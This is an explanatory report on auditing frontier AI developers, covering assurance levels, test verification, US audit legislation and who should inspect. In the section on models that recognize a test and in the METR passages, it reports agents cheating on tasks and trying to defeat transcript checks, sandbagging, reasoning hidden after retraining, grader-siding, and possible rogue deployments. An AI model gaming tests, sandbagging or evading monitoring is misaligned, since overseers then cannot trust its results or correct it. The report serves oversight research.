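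### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine depth of access, time and range of company records into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | Typical access | Can detect | Can't detect | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Interface to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
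| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
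| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independent teams; short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They based the dates for the top two levels on the assumption that large investments would start soon.

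The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and they may be low. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It needed AI agents to read the transcripts because there were more than a thousand, each extremely long. Even so, $1 million is a small sum for any company that California counts as a large developer.

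No developer appears to have announced an audit at either of the top two levels. The closest attempt may be a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

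The access was unusually deep, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But each company could redact its own information, and could have quietly withdrawn at any point before approving the use of that information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine any area of concern, and would stay for years.

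### Checking one claim

AAL-2 methods can check claims such as "we tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release." Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test each new model on 200 hacking tasks and to add safeguards if the model solves more than 20 percent of them. The developer reports a score of 14 percent and releases the model on May 20.

The inspector first finds out which version of the framework applied on that date, and asks for every run of the 200 tasks, including any the developer left out of its report. The inspector then checks the answer against computing records. If the records show three full runs and the developer has handed over one, the inspector asks for the other two.

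Next, the inspector draws a random sample of tasks, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and compares the log of each with the reported result. If the developer misreported 10 of the 200 results, a sample of 20 has a 66 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50 has a 95 percent chance. If it misreported only one, a sample of 50 has a 75 percent chance of missing it, so the inspector should also check the tasks that would be most alarming if the model had solved them.

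The inspector then reruns the 50 sampled tasks under the original conditions. Models don't give the same answer every time, so the results won't match exactly. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve about 7 of the 50, and anything from 2 to 12 could easily be due to chance, but 15 would need an explanation. It's also worth repeating the tasks with more time and better tools. If the score then rises to 30 percent, the developer did test the model, but the test understated what it can do, and the extra safeguards may have been necessary.

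Testing a model is of little use if customers are using a different one. The inspector can compute a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and compare it with the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use. The hashes may differ for an innocent reason, such as the developer compressing the weights to cut running costs. Matching hashes aren't conclusive either, because the company chooses which servers to show. So the inspector also sends the same prompts to the stored model and the public product, and checks whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical signatures among their AAL-2 methods. The inspector should also compare the filters, tools and standing instructions around the two models, since a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

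Last, the inspector compares the decision record with the framework. If managers approved the release on May 16 and the tests finished on May 18, the developer tested the model before release but made the decision to release it before it had the results. The inspector can ask the engineers and the managers separately what happened in those two days.

If everything matches, the inspector can report that the developer ran the tests it described, on the model it released, and followed its own procedure. The inspector still can't rule out that the company has a second, untested model, or that the model did badly on the tests on purpose.

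### Models that recognize a test

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms. A model may also do the opposite and behave unusually well because it has recognized a test. Developers' recent system cards, the reports they publish with new models, increasingly describe signs of such recognition. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model's low rate of deception might partly have reflected its awareness of being tested.

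The Hugging Face attack is an extreme example of this. Some of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and used the published paper about their test to predict how the scorer would check their work. According to METR, they predicted wrongly and put a great deal of work into defeating a check on their transcripts that OpenAI had not built.

Inspectors can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by using tasks from the developer's real work instead of obvious puzzles. They can also check the model's raw reasoning for statements that it seems to be in a test. This works less well if the developer has repeatedly retrained the model to correct reasoning that looked bad. Apollo argues that such retraining may teach the model to hide what it is thinking, even if each correction was reasonable. An inspector therefore needs the history of those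 corrections to know how far to trust the reasoning.

With deeper access, inspectors can fine-tune a model, which may reveal an ability it was holding back, and use white-box tools to look for internal patterns associated with deception. They can also compare copies saved during training to see whether a tendency is growing. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. In one scenario, an earlier copy sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40 percent of the time, and a late copy did so 87 percent of the time.

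None of these methods can prove that a model behaves the same way when it detects no sign of being watched. If a model often shows signs of recognizing tests, a clean result is weaker evidence, and the inspector should put more weight on safeguards that don't depend on how the model behaves. For example, an engineer can directly check whether a machine has an internet connection.

### Protecting what inspectors see

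Developers have good reason to worry about access this deep. The probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design. Logs may contain customers' personal data. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An inspector who visits several competitors could also accidentally pass know-how between them.

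Inspectors are themselves attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to public models from a researcher's poorly protected machine and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some outputs from sensitive models. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either case, and it has since hired a security lead. A developer could reasonably cite these incidents if an inspector asked to take away a copy of its model weights.

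The usual way to protect secrets is to keep the material at the company. Inspectors can read documents in a secure room, on computers that have no wireless connection and don't allow copying. Staff can escort them, and the inspectors' accounts can expire when the visit ends. Inspectors can also go through background checks and see only what their part of the work requires. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads the most sensitive files and passes on only its conclusions, and an inspectorate could work the same way. When logs contain personal data, inspectors will often need only a sample with names removed. Illinois allows security protocols for its audits.

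Some of these protections can weaken the inspection. If the company supplies the computers and records every file the inspectors open, it can learn what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues want the company to be unable to observe or influence the tests, so it would be better for someone outside the company to hold that record.

Protecting secrets can also give a developer control over the findings. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope, which left out how the behavior had arisen in training. It let the team publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and it could redact any other non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated at the top of its report whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face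 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation of causes would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. A public authority could protect secrets and keep control of its conclusions by receiving the full report and publishing a redacted version.

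### Tests that neither side can read

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. If a developer sees the questions in advance, even by accident, the questions may end up in the training data, and the model's later scores will mean little. Testing through the developer's own interface exposes the questions. The developer could give the tester the weights instead, but that would expose the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect both the questions and the model.

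One method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Each chip uses secret numbers set at the factory to sign a hash of the software it is running. Before sending anything, the developer and the tester check the signed hash against the software they agreed on. The developer then sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, each over an encrypted connection. The test starts only when both have approved the code. The results go to whoever they chose beforehand, and the enclave shuts down.

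Either side may also want to hide parts of its code. The software allows this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The tester can then be confident that the code won't leak the questions, even without being able to read all of it.

Google tried double-blind evaluation in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested the model with unused questions from a private safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only public stand-ins for the secret material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In Google's own account of the 2026 pilot,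 *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies.

The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using only approved functions, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues reported that the extra computing was under 5 percent and that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. The model fit on a single chip, but the largest models would need many enclaves working together. The method also covers only the test. An inspector would still have to check that the weights in the enclave were the ones customers were using, and would need the developer's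 records to learn what it did before release.

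## Routine announced audits, step by step

An auditor can check a developer's release decisions only after someone hires the auditor and the developer opens its records. No US law in force in December 2026 requires developers to have their safety frameworks audited. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Illinois has passed a law that will require audits, and a bill in Congress would require them nationwide.

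The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits from January 1, 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and that the house then passed it 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must start filing a disclosure statement with the state. The duty to write and follow a safety framework begins with the audit duty in January 2028. The two start dates probably explain why law firms have given different dates for the law.

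The federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19 but had not released its text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte and that the new version would add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. The July version is still the only full text, and its terms could change.

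### Which developers the audits cover

The federal bill contains two kinds of scheduled check. It calls the first a compliance audit and the second an assessment.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
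| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Question | Did the developer meet the Act's framework and disclosure duties? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Starts | January 1, 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take the work |
| Report goes first to | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department together |

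The Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit cover different companies. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent only $800 million on AI over three years would need only the Illinois one.

Both texts also keep the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The federal bill adds a spending test much like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a company that spent $10 billion on research and kept every model below 10²⁶ would still avoid all three checks. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though they would need to be lowered if better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model. AP reports that AVERI, the auditing institute, supports required audits for all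 frontier developers, which would go further than either text.

### Hiring the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The federal compliance audit has almost identical terms. Only the federal assessments require a government-licensed verifier. The developer arranges the visit, so no one needs to announce it.

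The two parties then have to settle what the audit covers. In Illinois it covers every duty in the Act's section on frameworks. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published the required report with each new model, sent the state its regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoided materially misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state is in a different section of the Act, so an auditor could complete the audit without establishing whether the developer had reported them all. The federal compliance audit covers only the framework.

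Suppose a developer hires an auditor in January 2029 to examine its conduct in 2028. (An audit begun in January 2028 would have had almost no period of compliance to examine.) The Illinois Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and in this example the auditor finishes in mid-April.

### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the Illinois auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. If the developer blacks out the threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the public version of its framework, the auditor can still read it.

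The FRONTIER Act has a broader access clause for both kinds of check. The developer must provide timely access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. The difference could matter when an auditor checks whether a test machine is isolated. Network diagrams and configuration files are clearly materials, but they show only how engineers meant to isolate the machine, and the auditor has to try it to find out whether it can reach the internet. The auditor also has to ask managers why they approved a release before the tests finished. An Illinois auditor could argue that the list of materials in that state's Act is not exhaustive, but a developer could reply that the word "materials" does not cover people.

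The Illinois Act lets the developer impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The developer may let the auditor read documents only on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These precautions make sense for files that a thief could use, but the Act doesn't limit how strict they can be. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare 20 sets of test logs with 20 approval records. The federal compliance audit has the same weakness. But for the six-monthly assessments, the bill requires protocols to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier must describe any material limit on access in its report.

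The Illinois Act has no procedure for settling disputes over what is "reasonably necessary". It lists failing to have the required audit as a punishable violation, but not refusing to provide a particular file. To punish a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the law required.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor can sample release decisions the same way as test results. Suppose the developer made 200 release decisions in 2028, counting new models, significant updates and new internal tools, and 10 of them broke its framework. The auditor picks 20 of the 200 at random and examines each one thoroughly.

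The easiest way to find the chance of catching at least one violation is to work out the chance of catching none. The first decision drawn has a 190 in 200 chance of being sound. If it is, 189 sound decisions remain among 199, and so on for 20 draws:

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34

So an auditor who samples 20 decisions has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Doubling the sample to 40 raises that chance to about 90 percent.

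A clean sample of 20 decisions can miss many violations. If 26 of the year's 200 decisions (13 percent) were violations, the same calculation gives a 5 percent chance of missing them all. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the auditor could rule out 27 or more violations, but not 26.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation in the sample. If the auditor has only a 50 percent chance of recognizing each one, perhaps because the logs are unclear, the chance of catching at least one of the original 10 falls from 66 percent to about 40 percent.

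A bigger problem is that the developer supplies the list. If it leaves out all 10 bad decisions, the auditor will find none of them, even by checking all 190 that remain. If it leaves out five, a sample of 20 from the remaining 195 has only a 42 percent chance of including a violation. Decisions can be left out without any dishonesty. For example, a team may have given an internal agent wider permissions and called it a settings change, so nobody entered it in the register as a release.

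Financial auditors deal with this by also working in the other direction. They start from evidence that somebody else created for another purpose and look for the matching entry in the register. Here the auditor could take 20 random changes from the server logs that show which model versions went into use, and check that each has an approval on file. If 10 of the 200 changes in the logs are missing from the register, this check has the same 66 percent chance of finding at least one. It fails if the logs are also incomplete, so the auditor would do well to try a second source, such as computing records or the system that grants staff access to models.

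### The report and its readers

After the audit, the Illinois Act requires a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". If the auditor found material deviations, the report must describe and explain them, give the developer's reasons and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must list the people who did the work, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they examined.

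The developer receives the report first. In the example, if it arrives on April 16, 2029, the developer has until May 16 to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what was redacted, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

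The Illinois General Assembly gave state officials no right to see that full report. They can request only a redacted version. The Act does exempt unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, so the drafters evidently thought it might do so somehow. The Act also gives officials no right to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or test its models. They are entitled to the redacted audit, the disclosure statement, incident reports within 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general would have to rely on other powers to get anything more.

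Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department and the US attorney general can see an assessment's unredacted report and supporting materials on request. For compliance audits, one clause gives them only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. Congress would need to reconcile the two clauses. Unlike the Illinois Act, the bill also lets officials challenge a redaction in a published assessment.

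In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the attorney general may be able to base a lawsuit on a bad audit report. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A bad audit doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, and the developer has no express duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

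### Following a framework or judging it

An audit can find perfect compliance with a bad framework. The developer in the earlier example released its model without extra safeguards because the model had scored 14 percent on the hacking tasks, below the framework's 20 percent threshold. The developer passes a compliance audit if it ran the test properly and the score was below the threshold. An assessment of adequacy would cover whether 20 percent was a sensible threshold and whether the test gave the model enough time to show what it could do.

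The two checks can also give different results when a developer with excellent safeguards breaks its own unusually strict framework once, for example by running a test a day late.

Checking compliance has the advantage that two competent auditors with the same evidence should usually agree. It also gives the developer an incentive to promise less, because a company that could fail an audit for writing "we test for at least 20 days" can make failure almost impossible by writing "we test for an appropriate period" instead. The Illinois Act requires a framework to cover ten subjects but, like California's law, leaves its substance to the developer. The FRONTIER Act would limit that discretion by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Assessing internal controls takes the auditor a little beyond checking compliance, since a company can follow its procedures all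 year even if nobody in charge could stop a release.

For very large developers, the bill would also have a verifier judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It contains no formula, but the simplest reading compares the expected benefit with the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost. If a model's expected benefits were $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, any probability below 2 percent would be acceptable under that reading. Many people would consider even a 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster far too high. The result also depends heavily on the forecast of benefits, which a developer has a strong incentive to make large.

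So assessments address a more important question than compliance audits do, but much less reliably. It makes sense to do both, because if a verifier judges adequacy too generously, the compliance audit at least establishes what the company did.

### Fourteen, seven and thirty days

Unlike the compliance audits, the federal assessment has a timetable for corrective action. Suppose the verifier reruns the hacking test with more time, gets a score of 30 percent, and recommends longer tests and a lower threshold. The developer and the Commerce Department both receive the report on March 1.

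1. **By March 15**, 14 days after receiving the report, the developer must tell the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. In this case, it agrees to longer tests but keeps the 20 percent threshold.
2. **By March 22**, seven days after receiving that answer, the verifier must give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. It decides that longer tests alone are not enough.
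3. **By March 31**, 30 days after receiving the original report, the developer must send the Commerce Department its framework, a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy.

If both sides use all their time, the developer has nine days between the verifier's opinion and the final deadline. That may be enough to change a written threshold but hardly enough to rebuild a testing system, so developers will often respond with plans. A later assessment would have to check whether they carried them out.

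The developer in the example could meet every deadline and still keep its 20 percent threshold. The bill requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but doesn't expressly require it to accept them. Later regulations would specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. The bill also doesn't require the verifier's opinion of the response to be published, so the public could learn that the verifier had found a weakness in March but not that it considered the company's response inadequate. The Commerce Department would know, and could order another assessment or, in an emergency, restrict the model.

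### Old findings, cost and box-ticking

Yearly audits inform the public long after the events they cover. In the Illinois example, the public would not read about a decision made in early January 2028 until May 2029, 16 months later. By then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

That is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as certification that the current model is safe, but a weaker reason not to hold audits at all. A broken promise from 2028 is still evidence of how the company makes decisions, and its decision-making tends to change more slowly than its models. The federal bill also shortens the interval to six months for the biggest companies, lets the verifier report more often, and requires extra reports when new information overturns an earlier conclusion. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, waiting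 for a better method could make the first auditors' job harder.

The cost objection is strongest for companies near the bottom of the federal range. A developer with just over $50 million in revenue over three years earns about $17 million a year, so a $1 million audit would take 6 percent of its annual revenue. But to be covered, it would also have to spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would be about 0.3 percent of that. The fee is affordable, but it doesn't include the time the developer's engineers would spend finding and explaining the logs.

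Duplication could annoy developers more than the price of the audits. One company might need an Illinois audit, a federal audit and two federal assessments every year. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by letting the state accept compliance with a federal law instead of the Act if the federal law is substantially equivalent or stricter, including on independent audits.

The July version of the federal bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. A company that met the Illinois revenue test but not the federal spending test could then avoid a required audit altogether. Trahan's November outline would instead preserve state laws that protect the public more, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes.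 The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is little guide to the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

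The objection that audits can become box-ticking is harder to answer. An auditor could confirm that a framework has something under all ten headings, that the company published it on time, and that every release has a signature, without opening a test log. The required description of methods offers some protection, because readers can see whether the auditor sampled decisions, checked the list against other records and reran any tests. If the description mentions only policies and interviews, the audit may have been superficial.

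The Illinois Act tries to set a minimum by requiring audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, that phrase refers to detailed rules that accountants have developed over decades. Frontier AI has proposals, such as the four assurance levels, but none is as well established. So an auditor who spends two weeks reading policies and one who spends three months testing them could both plausibly claim to have met the Act's standard.

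## Who should do the inspecting

An auditor who can choose between two weeks of reading and three months of testing may be swayed by whoever awards next year's contract. In Illinois that will be the developer, which can replace an auditor whose report it disliked. To avoid this, a legislature could send public officials to do the inspecting, license the private auditors, or station officials inside the companies.

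### Four arrangements

Besides government inspectors and private auditors, the options include licensed verifiers and resident officials. Licensed verifiers are private firms, but a public body approves their methods and can stop them from operating. Resident officials are government inspectors stationed permanently at the company. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two at every operating nuclear power plant.

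| | Expertise | Independence | Cost | Speed | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Hard to hire on public salaries; can use secret intelligence | Strong toward the company, weaker toward politicians | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Slow to build up | Whatever the statute grants, including penalties |
| Private auditors paid by the developer | Can pay market salaries | Weak, since the client can replace them | Developer pays | Quick to start | Access under the contract or an audit law; no penalties |
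| Licensed verifiers | As for private auditors, with a required minimum | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Developer pays the verifier; the state pays for supervision | Slow until licensing rules exist, then quick | Access backed by penalties; can refer cases to officials |
| Resident officials | Know one company very well | At risk from familiarity | Highest public cost per company | Quickest to notice a problem | As for government inspectors |

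Most of the difference in expertise between private firms and governments probably comes from pay. A private firm can match the salary of an engineer leaving a frontier developer, but a government usually can't.

Public employment also doesn't guarantee independence from political pressure. Inspectors at the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on two Anthropic models, might be pushed to visit a disfavored company more often.

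### Which tasks need a public body

A legislature can divide the job among different kinds of inspectors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and compared who does each in nine systems of oversight. The systems were mostly American and included the certification of aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of radio equipment and audits of company accounts.

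Public bodies did more of the work where an audit was "critical". Stein and colleagues call an audit critical when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, checking a company's claims is expensive, and the evidence is sensitive. For aircraft, officials take a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. The number of companies also matters, because officials can't test every radio on sale but could visit every builder of large airliners.

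On this reasoning, public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box evaluations of critical risks, such as those to national security. Private firms could run black-box tests and audit governance and security, under public oversight. For example, government specialists might search a model's internals for hidden knowledge of pathogens, while a private auditor checked whether managers had signed off each release.

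The study is better evidence about what governments do than about what works. Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure whether any of the nine systems was effective, and they ranked industries using rough proxies, such as the number of news results to gauge public concern. Their advice on security audits also seems to conflict with their own criteria. They describe these audits as sensitive, and in their nuclear example public bodies both collect and judge the evidence on cybersecurity. An auditor who learns how a developer guards its weights has information that a foreign government would pay for, so there is a fair case for having officials do at least the security audits.

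They would accept auditors chosen by the company only where the risks are well understood and the tests standardized. Frontier AI doesn't meet that condition yet, but it may come closer. Schuett and colleagues expect rules for developers to become more specific over time, and specific rules are cheaper to enforce. If so, private auditors could gradually take over tasks that now need an official's judgment.

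### Officials with a desk at the company

Until then, Schuett and colleagues recommend close oversight, partly because they assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public. The most literal form of this would be an official based in a developer's offices. A resident official could ask an engineer the same day why a test machine had an internet connection, whereas a yearly auditor might learn of it months later. The official might also hear about a decision that nobody had entered in the register of releases.

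The cost of stationing resident inspectors at a handful of companies would be manageable. Four inspectors at each of six developers, 24 in total, would cost $7.2 million a year at $300,000 each, including overheads. That is small compared with the developers' spending, but nearly half the yearly budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The bigger worry is that resident inspectors will grow too close to the company. They eat lunch with the people they inspect, depend on them for explanations, and may hope to work for them. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the Bank's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The nuclear regulator limits this risk by moving residents to another site after seven years at most. AI developers could hire an inspector away much sooner, so a temporary ban on joining the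 company after a posting would probably matter more than rotation.

Stationing a resident inspector on site is also less useful at an AI company than at a power station. The inspector may sit in San Francisco while the training run takes place on servers in another state, and a monitoring failure isn't visible in the office. Residents would need their own access to logs and to the channels where staff report problems. Otherwise, they would learn mainly what people chose to tell them.

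### Who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required certain highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose its own private auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

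The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half to stay under the old rules. For the rest they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
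- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down whatever number the client needed.

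Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. They reported higher pollution, even though the plants they visited were starting to pollute less. Averaged across pollutants, actual emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with how widely plants differ from one another. Most of the fall came from the plants that had been polluting most.

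The result is unusually strong evidence because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random. But those plants got all the changes together, so the result can't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the central pool might get much less than the full effect.

Pollution is also easier to check than a safety framework. An engineer can return to the same chimney a week later with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some audit tasks at AI developers are similarly checkable, such as rerunning a hacking test or matching releases to approvals. No instrument can settle whether a 20 percent threshold is strict enough, though, and two honest verifiers could disagree. But that seems like a reason to worry more about who pays the verifiers, since a lenient opinion is harder to expose than a false reading.

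For AI, the equivalent would be a levy on developers, which a public body would use to assign auditors and pay a second team to repeat some of their work. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar system, in which a public body appoints firms from a pool according to their expertise. A pure lottery might not suit a field with only three or four competent firms, some of which would have conflicts of interest with some developers.

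### How a verifier would get and lose a license

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead have each developer choose and pay the licensed verifier that assesses it every six months.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and how it would keep up with the technology. It would also list its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its staff. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on the decision.

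The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license on finding any of these:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, or broke its other duties under the bill.
- Some change compromised its independence.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- Models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.

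A verifier has a defense to the last of these if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This rewards candor, which is presumably the aim. But it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recommending long lists of fixes, and officials would then struggle to tell which ones mattered.

The bill's conflict-of-interest ban, which covers financial interests and result-based pay, applies only to the yearly compliance auditors, not to the licensed verifiers, whose work is more important. The bill leaves the verifiers' conflicts to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must require verifiers to report their funding and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The person who signs each assessment must certify that the verifier is free of conflicts as those regulations define them.

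The regulations could turn out stricter than the ban, or much weaker. A hard case would be an engineer who left a developer last year and still holds its shares. Verifiers will want to hire such engineers because they know where the problems are likely to be, but a harsh report on the developer could cost the engineers a lot of money.

### The case for a market

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks this design would stay up to date better than technical standards written into law, because officials would define the goal and verifiers would update their methods as models changed. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete to meet objectives that the government sets. King expects verification work to attract former engineers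 from AI companies, insurance experts and staff from public safety institutes.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likewise values competition between verifiers and the power to revoke licenses. It wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that outside auditing appealed to both large developers and safety advocates, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

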